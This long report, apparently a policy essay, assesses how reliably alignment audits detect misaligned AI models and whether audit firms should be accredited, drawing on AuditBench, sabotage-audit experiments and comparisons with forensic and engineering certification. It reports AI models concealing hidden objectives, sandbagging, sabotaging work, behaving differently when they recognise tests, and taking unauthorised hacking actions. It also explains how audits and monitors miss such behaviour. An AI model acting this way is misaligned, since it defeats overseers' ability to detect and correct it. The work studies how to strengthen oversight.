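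Planting a flaw clumsily can also make it harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published sets of planted models and found that some had lost part of their ability to hold a conversation or reason normally. One set included models trained to answer only "yes" or "no", which therefore can't explain their decisions to an auditor. A common tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. Because an artificial test can make a method look better or worse than it is, simply marking down every score on planted flaws would not correct for the problem, and nobody knows how large the correction should be.

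Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model with a planted flaw shows the flaw reliably, keeps its general knowledge, still converses well, reasons in the same style as the original model and doesn't reveal the flaw in its internal activity. None of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed had reported all five checks. A validation study should report all five, plant flaws in several ways and include some flaws that the auditors' tools have never been used on.

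A test of audit methods should also include flaws that nobody planted directly. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then asserted that AI should enslave humanity when asked unrelated questions. The researchers knew the cause of the problem but had not chosen its form. An audit method that finds side effects like this one is more likely to find natural flaws than a method that finds only what researchers wrote into the training data.

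This requirement matters because auditors could catch 85% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones, with specificity still at 90%.

| Chance of misalignment before the audit | After a clean audit with 85% sensitivity | After a clean audit with 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 8% |
| 50% | 14% | 44% |

If a model had a 10% chance of having a real flaw before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 8%. The auditing firm could still truthfully advertise that it catches 85% of planted flaws.

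### Models that recognise a test

An auditor learns about a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way during the audit. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

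A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Kaplan cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* describes a model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations until researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

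More testing may not help if a model can detect tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of relevant conversations. If an auditor holds 300 of them, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Now suppose the model detects that 70% of the conversations are tests and behaves well in those. Only the other 90 can then reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 40%. If every test conversation shares a feature that the model uses to detect tests, the auditor will never see the misbehaviour, however many conversations they hold.

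Examiners could plant flaws that disappear when the model recognises a test, then check whether the audit method still finds them. Kaplan notes that researchers have already trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted during tests as it did with real users. An audit method that finds ordinary planted flaws but misses these shouldn't qualify for use on models that can recognise tests.

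Examiners could also check whether the model can tell the auditor's conversations from real ones. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring but not conclusive. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08, so a low score may only mean that the examiner asked the wrong questions. The check also assumes that the model answers honestly, which examiners looking for deception can't take for granted.

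An auditor is sometimes right to give no verdict. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so frequently said it was being tested. An accreditor should treat that decision as competent work.

### Measuring again for each new generation

Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their work on a second small model, the ranking of training methods by how hard they made quirks to find sometimes changed. They warn that a technique validated on one model needs further testing on others.

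A change of settings can matter as much as a change of model. One of the models that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often turn reasoning down to save money, so a validation study has to test both settings.

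Old error rates can also hide a growing problem. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows mathematically that when audits detect less as models grow, audited alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls. Suppose one model has 10 flaws and auditors detect 60% of them, while its successor has 20 and they detect 30%. Both reports list six flaws, and readers can tell that the second model has about twice as many only if they know both detection rates.

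Repeating a full study for every release, with at least 59 flawed models and as many sound ones, would be impractical. A more practical scheme would require a full study for each new generation and a short check after smaller updates. If the short check required a method to catch at least 14 of 20 planted flaws, a method with 85% sensitivity would fail by chance only about 2% of the time. If its sensitivity had dropped to 50%, it would fail about 94% of the time. But at 75% sensitivity it would still pass almost 80% of the time, so a series of short checks could miss a gradual decline.

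Only a developer can plant flaws in a new model whose weights it keeps private. An independent body would have to specify the flaws, supervise the training and keep the auditors from learning which flaws were planted. If the developer refused, the accreditor could limit the credential to models the method had been tested on, but that would exclude the models people worry about most.

### No answer key for natural misalignment

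Even if all five requirements are met for planted flaws, the audit's sensitivity to natural ones can remain unknown. To measure it, researchers would need a collection of models known to be naturally misaligned, including those that auditors had missed. The truth about natural cases is often unknown, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives as a reason for working with deliberately flawed models.

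The problem is worst for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a deception detector requires confidently labelled examples, which nobody has. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief to achieve something, so labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does this by instinct. A language model that misleads someone may likewise be following a learned reflex, or playing a role that its instructions seemed to call for.

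In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. An auditor could prove that the summaries were slanted, but it is much harder to establish whether the model was trying to fool the monitor. Fine-tuning doesn't settle the question, because researchers still have to find out what the fine-tuned model believes. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model never writes down.

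Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors tested on simple cases also work on strategic deception. An accreditor can avoid part of this difficulty by validating claims about what models do, such as "this model slants its summaries", and leaving out claims about intent, but that doesn't help with bad behaviour that no auditor has seen.

An auditor's track record can't establish its error rate either. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. PCAST points out that this assumes the bureau knew of every mistake. An audit firm that says it has never cleared a misaligned model would be making the same assumption.

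However, some mistakes are discovered later. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope in real cases. Years after the verdicts, it found that 11% of the matches were wrong.

Incidents are beginning to show what earlier checks of AI models missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. However, incidents are more likely to reveal flaws that cause visible trouble than those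 that don't.

Repeat audits by other teams can provide a rough estimate of how many flaws remain hidden. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 12 confirmed flaws in a model and a second team, working separately, finds 10, six of which are also on the first team's list. The first team caught six of the second team's 10, which suggests a sensitivity of about 60% and, since it found 12, a total of about 20 flaws. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams' successes are independent. Teams with similar tools will tend to find the same easy flaws, and the overlap will overstate both teams' sensitivity. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team's tools can detect.

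Developers can extend the answer key after a model's release, because they see far more of its behaviour than any auditor does. Suppose a firm with a claimed sensitivity of 85% has cleared 40 models. If the other figures in the earlier example were right, fewer than one of the 40 should be misaligned on average. If developers later found serious hidden flaws in six, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in 10,000, and the accreditor should conclude that the firm's sensitivity was lower than claimed or that misalignment was much more common than 10%. If developers found none, the claim might be correct, or the developers might not have looked hard. To use this evidence, an accreditor would have to require developers to keep looking after a clean audit and to report what they find, even when no outsider has noticed a problem.

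## How current alignment audits perform when tested

Since 2025, researchers have tested auditors by giving them models with planted flaws and counting how many flaws the auditors find. Auditors do fairly well when they have good access to the model and the flaw appears often. They do much worse when the model has been trained more strongly not to confess. Hardly anyone has counted the auditors' false alarms.

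### Four teams and one hidden objective

The first of these tests was a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One invented error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that didn't call for it. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was.

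In an auditing game described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the flaw in a model. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies. This result alone is not strong evidence for giving auditors full access, because if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. All four teams also examined the same model, so the three teams' success may not carry over to other flaws. The game included no sound model, so it did not test whether the teams would wrongly condemn one.

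Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had auditors look for models that deliberately underperform on tests. Auditors who could only question the models and read their answers couldn't identify the underperforming ones. The two games give some support to a credential that excludes models the auditor can reach only through a chat window, as the invented one for Hallam Audit does.

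Games like these are hard to repeat because they need several skilled teams at once, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Researchers have therefore begun to replace the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

### What automated auditors find

Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic built three agents for *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). The first investigates a model freely, using conversation and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective of the model from the first game in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings from many separate attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

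That improvement is smaller than it looks, because four attempts would do as well if they were independent and one right answer among them were enough (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Either the attempts tended to fail for the same reasons, or the pooling agent had trouble picking out the right answer. A firm that runs an automated auditor a hundred times therefore shouldn't assume it has done the work of a hundred audits.

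The second agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The third agent writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has already named, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. It can help an auditor investigate a suspected behaviour, but not find one that nobody suspects.

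AuditBench, the set of 56 models that supplied the flaw in the imagined audit, is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator a limit of 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words) for each audit. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if a second AI model judged any of them correct. The investigator made 16 attempts at every model in each set-up, or 896 attempts per set-up.

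| What the investigator had besides chat | Share of attempts that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, run with its standard instructions | 30.9% |
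| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model, which seems to contradict the lesson of the first game. But an ordinary chat window isn't enough to use them, because the auditor has to control the raw text that goes into the model. None of the 13 set-ups let the investigator search the training data. Access to that data was part of what the successful human teams had, and searching it was the step that helped most in the imagined audit.

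Tools that read internal activity helped in some cases. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator found the flaw in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and to criticism of government. The investigator succeeded in 14 attempts with a different interpretability tool, and in 15 with each of two outside tools. Across all the models tested, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, which supports the concern about a syllabus built around them.

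### Why the training method matters so much

Half the AuditBench models learned their flaw from documents that describe it, and half from sample conversations that demonstrate it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a less effective or a more effective method. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that learned from documents and had the less effective training, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from demonstrations and had the more effective training.

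The difference in detection rates matters a lot to someone reading a clean audit. In the earlier example, 10% of models are misaligned and the audit clears 90% of sound ones. A clean result then lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 5.7% if the audit detects 51.3% of flaws, but only to about 8.8% if it detects 22.2%.

The ranking of the tools also changed. Text completion with a helper found the flaw more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents. On the hardest group of models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training could create false confidence, because nobody knows which kind best resembles the models auditors will face. A certifying body that tested firms only on the easier models could pass firms that find almost nothing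 in the harder ones.

A good tool can also make an audit worse. Investigators with Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to follow up on problems Petri had flagged. They found one flaw, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for investigators who could only chat with the model. But they found another, withholding information to protect animals, in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for those using chat alone. This was partly because Petri's standard instructions concentrate on high-stakes sabotage and didn't cover this kind of flaw. Still, an accreditor can't assume that a firm will do well because the tool it uses has had good results.

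Steering for honesty failed in a more worrying way, because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator wasted its time on these false leads, and a hurried human auditor might have reported them as findings.

AuditBench can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model, because every model in it has a planted flaw. The investigator must also name ten possible flaws whatever it finds, so it would name ten even for a sound model. The percentages therefore measure how often the planted flaw is among the investigator's ten guesses, which is a much easier task than deciding whether a model is fit to release.

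The figures could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that may make the flaws easier to find. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Stronger agents are now available and might well score higher, though the models that most need auditing have improved too.

### A blind test of a developer's own audit

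Anthropic has tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

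Bowman correctly classified all five models, three saboteurs and two sound ones. He put the chance that each saboteur was working against Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each sound model below 50%. This is one of the few tests that includes sound models, and the auditor didn't know which they were, but it is very small. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have had a one in ten chance of picking them at random. At 95% confidence, the results are consistent with a miss rate as high as 63% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

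On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected incriminating conversations for all three, and its notes on each conversation almost always described the sabotage correctly. But it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report, because all five models also misbehaved in vaguer ways, which raised the general level of suspicion. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

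An accreditor could use that result even before anyone settles which methods work. Requiring a person to read the highest-scoring transcripts adds little work and doesn't depend on a particular tool, and there is now direct evidence for doing it.

The saboteurs made no effort to hide, however, which Treutlein and colleagues identify as the main limitation of their work. In the middle of one task, a saboteur even wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to harm Anthropic. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to the company, which made them easier to catch. Even so, Bowman missed some evidence. When the researchers later had one saboteur complete the words "The next time I'm deployed", it described a plan to insert security holes. The test gives good reason to think that the audit would catch a crude saboteur, provided a competent person reads the transcripts,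 but it can't support a claim about a model that conceals its aims. The people who designed the test, trained the saboteurs and did the auditing all worked on the company's side, so the test doesn't meet PCAST's independence condition.

### Models that nobody has tampered with

Auditors of a real model can't check their findings against a known answer, so outsiders have mostly judged the developer's argument that the model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claimed it was "very unlikely" that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour generally and was unknown to the company. It gave four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models had received, and its alignment assessment. It rated misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds.

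Four moderate reasons make a strong case only if they don't share a weakness. If models behave well whenever they suspect a test, Anthropic's assessment of the new models would be misleading, and so would much of its experience with the earlier ones, which were also assessed. Anthropic acknowledged in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples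 that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, as METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For a review earlier in the year, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR had received other material as well as the unredacted report. Neither review amounts to an audit of a model or yields an error rate.

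METR's reasoning matters for accreditation. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its safety depends little on the quality of the alignment audit. As models become more capable, the case for their safety has to rely more on the audit. An accreditor who relied on the current record of few disasters would be crediting auditors with safety that came partly from the models' limits.

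Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the field is moving too quickly towards verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort confirming companies' claims, most of which are too vague to confirm, and more effort producing evidence that other scientists can check.

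METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR charted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended and how deceptive it had been. A common scale like this would at least let two auditors see whether they disagree.

### Has anyone audited the same model twice?

The four-team game is the closest thing to a test of whether auditors agree on a planted flaw. There seem to be no published studies in which two teams separately audited the same production model.

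The closest case to two auditors independently examining the same model was unplanned. During cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an auditor who stopped after five attempts would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations on the same day in October. Both knew beforehand that the model had misbehaved, so their reports can't show whether two auditors would have noticed the misbehaviour independently.

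The institute replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. An audit that relies heavily on asking a model what it would do could miss this kind of behavior.

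People can also disagree about what an incident means. After the separate cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin that included the letter, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. By the end of August, the company attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor security (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If one company can change its reading of the same events within weeks, two audit firms could easily reach different conclusions about them.

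There is also a little evidence about how well auditors can find incidents by searching past transcripts. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed the fourth of these incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

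Testing whether an audit finds known cases again is sensible, and more audits should do it. But four cases are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 53%. The reviewer was a Claude model looking for misconduct by other Claude models, so it may share some of their blind spots.

### Models that respond to who is asking

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran the Transluce study that led the imagined firm to disguise its staff. They varied the user while keeping the task the same, using 280 identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the public. For each identity, they gave Claude models four kinds of task, including predicting their own behavior in a dilemma and handling requests that might or might not be harmful.

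When the user seemed to be a famous person in AI, Claude was on average only 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it scored other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. But some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user seemed to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Only 23 of the 280 identities were well-known safety researchers, but they were the top five and eight of the top ten by size of effect.

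People like these run alignment audits, and if they use their own accounts, they may meet a model that is more hesitant and thoughtful than the one the public gets. Using invented names doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model could have a tendency that appears only with a particular real person. AuditBench includes a model with a planted flaw of this type, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The default investigator rarely found the flaw, and none of the interpretability tools helped. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

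Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the shifts, and their tasks weren't searches for hidden goals. The pattern does seem general. Of the 24 models they tested from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. In a full repeat on GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell came 45th.

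The researchers also checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity or being tested. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 30% of cases and being tested in 7.7%. In the latest GPT and Claude models, both figures were below 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

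In the EvalDetectBench experiments, models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance when asked. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that a model may rarely mention unprompted that it suspects a test. A model's silence is therefore very weak evidence for an auditor's claim that it "showed no awareness of being tested."

Stated awareness of being tested doesn't fall in every setting. When Britain's AI Security Institute replayed its hacking scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better aligned, because they were better at recognizing tests, or both, and the attack rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

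Some auditors would examine how models behave in real use instead. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real conversations don't let an auditor anticipate a problem before it happens. Both are right, and an auditor with time for both methods could use tests to discover what a model might do and samples to find out whether it does.

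### The case for imperfect audits

Auditors can answer all this by pointing to what they have found. The automated agent that held hundreds of conversations at once was used to assess Claude 4, and it found behaviours that Anthropic later described in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. One was a tendency to drift into blissful spiritual talk. Nobody had planted this tendency, so it is a small but real example of an audit method finding a natural quirk.

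The 2026 break-ins are a more serious example. Anthropic identified two alignment problems behind them, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and it had described both in earlier system cards. So its auditors had noticed the tendencies, but they hadn't shown how much damage those tendencies could do once a model had internet access and a hacking task.

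Finding a tendency and estimating its importance seem to be separate skills. Anthropic has cautioned that the frequencies in its audits are only rough, because auditors search for interesting failures and tailor their scenarios to particular models. A benchmark that awards a point for naming a flaw doesn't test whether an auditor can estimate how often it will occur or how much it matters. An accreditor could test this by asking candidates to predict how often a planted flaw will appear in a new set of conversations.

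Defenders also make the good argument that repeated audits can catch flaws a single audit misses. Suppose each audit has a 30% chance of detecting a flaw that persists through four releases. If auditors examine every release and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one audit finds the flaw is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Early audits also give developers less reason to assume that nobody will look. And if an auditor finds a flaw and someone else reproduces it, a low detection rate is no reason to doubt it.

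The weak point is again the assumption that audits are independent, because a tool that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again. A developer that repeats the same failed audit four times will spend four times as much and may gain unwarranted confidence. Changing the auditors and techniques between releases would make the assumption more reasonable.

The defence is a convincing argument for doing audits, since even a poor search will sometimes find something worth fixing. But it doesn't help a reader who has a clean report and wants to know what the auditor would have missed.

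### Which techniques have known error rates

For that reader, the published figures are patchy.

| Technique | Success on known cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI investigator with one of the AuditBench tool sets | 22% to 58% of attempts | No known figure |
| Automated auditor with a person reading the transcripts | 3 of 3 overt saboteurs | 0 of 2 sound models |
| Human team with weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams, all on one flaw | No known figure |
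| Search of past transcripts for serious incidents | 4 of 4 known incidents found again | No known figure |
| Search of training data by itself | No known figure | No known figure |
| Expert review of a developer's risk report | No known figure | No known figure |

Only the first row includes enough attempts to give a measured detection rate, and that rate is for a small AI investigator looking for planted flaws in one base model. None of these techniques has a measured detection rate for natural misalignment. The work in the final row is among the hardest to grade, yet it includes much of what outside evaluators have published about real models this year and has the most influence on public debate.

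Several of the gaps would be cheap to fill. Researchers could run the AuditBench investigator on models without planted flaws and let it report that it found nothing. This would give a first estimate of false alarms within weeks. They could also test the investigator with access to training data. Two firms could audit the same open model without conferring. An accreditor that wants to approve methods by 2027 could fund all three studies now and require applicants to take part.

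## What happened when other fields certified practitioners early

Software engineering, bite-mark examination, midwifery and accounting each credentialed practitioners, or debated doing so, when the evidence for their methods was as patchy as it is for alignment audits. Some of these cases support accrediting auditors now and others support waiting, and comparing them is more useful than studying any one alone.

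### The software exam that ran out of candidates

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which campaigned for the licence. The state's engineering board asked two computing societies to help define what its exams should test. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as "premature" and withdrew from the societies' joint committee in June 2000.

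ACM (2002) later explained its two main objections to licensing software engineers. The only licence available was that of a Professional Engineer (PE), and every candidate had to pass an exam that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. That objection was specific to American engineering law, but the second applies almost word for word to alignment auditing. The public would read a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could build consistently reliable software, and ACM's council thought the state of knowledge was "too immature to give such assurances".

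In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson (2002) reported that an ACM task force they had chaired unanimously concluded that licensing would be neither practical nor effective. Researchers had done little scientific evaluation of software engineering techniques, so people would struggle to agree on what an exam should cover. Examiners typically took three years to update an engineering exam, and most states' licences lasted for life. Because candidates had sued over subjectively graded answers, the exam body had switched entirely to multiple-choice questions, which Knight and Leveson thought could hardly test someone's skill at building safety-critical systems.

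An exam with planted flaws would suit alignment auditors better than multiple choice, but people would still argue about marks. If a firm reports "political bias" in a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the examiners must decide whether that is close enough to count. If accreditation is worth millions to a firm, some of those that fail will sue. Examiners may then prefer to plant flaws that are easy to mark.

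Knight and Leveson also described how a practice could become entrenched without an official list of methods. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers because programming wasn't a licensed profession. Once engineers were licensed, people could sue them for malpractice, and juries would decide what counted as good practice. Insurers would then charge less to engineers who followed that practice, so an engineer who knew a safer method might have to pay more for insurance to use it.

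Parnas (2002) made the best-known argument for licensing in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*. He pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in medical devices and aircraft, so the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied to the people who wrote it. He was surely right about the need, but nearly every American state exempted engineers who worked for a company. As Knight and Leveson noted, licensing there would have covered consultants and teachers but missed almost everyone who wrote safety-critical code.

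Texas at first licensed software engineers on experience alone. It closed that route in 2006, but there was no software exam until 2013, so in the meantime applicants had to sit an exam in another branch of engineering. Alignment auditors could end up in the same position if a law requires them to be accredited before anyone has built a suitable exam. Firms would then use whichever exams exist, and those test security or management systems.

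Few people took the software engineering exam once it was introduced. NCEES, the council that runs America's engineering exams, reported 81 candidates in the first five sittings. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time takers, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES decided in 2018 to drop it after one last sitting in April 2019. Its director of exam services told the National Society of Professional Engineers that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession. IEEE-USA, which had helped develop the exam, said candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam that many competent software engineers had no preparation for.

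An exam for alignment auditors would also have to spread its costs over few candidates. The software exam averaged about 16 candidates a sitting, and fewer firms than that may be able to audit a frontier model. If a new set of test models cost $800,000 to train and check, each firm would have to pay $50,000 a sitting with 16 firms, or $160,000 with five. Without a subsidy, the examiners would soon be reusing old models.

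It's hard to say whether waiting helped or harmed software. Practice changed enormously after 1998. Git, which most developers now use to track changes to their code, appeared in 2005, so no syllabus from the 1990s could have covered it. But a licence that exempted most programmers wouldn't have stopped them from adopting Git, so little of that progress can be credited to waiting. There also seems to be no study of whether licensed engineers in Texas wrote safer software than unlicensed ones. The case is therefore only weak evidence for delay. It does show that a voluntary credential may disappear if the law doesn't require it and employers don't ask for it, and that kind of failure does fairly little harm.

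### Certified examiners of bite marks

The bite-mark examiners' credential survived. These examiners compare an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. Until 1974, forensic dentists mostly identified disaster victims, for whom they often had full dental records, and they doubted that a mark in skin could reveal who had made it. *Forensic bitemark identification* (Saks, Albright and colleagues, 2016) describes how this changed. In a California murder trial, *People v. Marx*, three dentists agreed to make an exception because the bite was on the nose, where skin is firm, and was the clearest they had ever seen. An appeals court approved their evidence in 1975. Other courts then cited *Marx* as authority for bite-mark identification in general, and forensic dentists came to believe that they could identify people from bite marks.

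The American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) began certifying examiners in the 1970s, after a published study had already found high error rates in identifying bite marks. In that 1975 study, David Whittaker asked examiners to identify bites in pigskin, which holds a mark better than living human skin does. They got 24% wrong under ideal conditions and 91% wrong when they worked from photographs taken a day after the bite.

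Tests of certified examiners also found high error rates. In 1999 the board offered its 95 members a test with four bite marks and seven sets of teeth to compare with each. Only 26 returned it by the deadline. Their median error rate was 12.5%, but the scoring was very generous. An examiner who blamed the wrong person was marked wrong on that person and on the real biter, but right on the other five sets of teeth. Because the worst possible error rate was 27%, Saks and colleagues put the effective rate at 46%. In a 2001 study, certified examiners linked a bite to someone who hadn't made it 15.9% of the time on average, and the worst of them did so 45.5% of the time.

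Freeman and Pretty (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, tested whether certified examiners agreed that an injury was a bite at all. They put photographs of 100 injuries online without case details. Examiners had to say whether they could give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite or only suggestive of one, and whether they could see the jaw arches and individual tooth marks. Of the 103 certified examiners contacted, 39 finished all 100 cases.

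*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners reached 90% agreement across the three questions in only 8 of the 100 cases. Nobody knew the right answers, so the study could measure only agreement, not accuracy. Still, when experts can't agree whether a mark is a bite, a court has little reason to trust them about who made it. A small British study in 2016 found that some examiners changed their own answers when they looked at the same marks eight weeks later.

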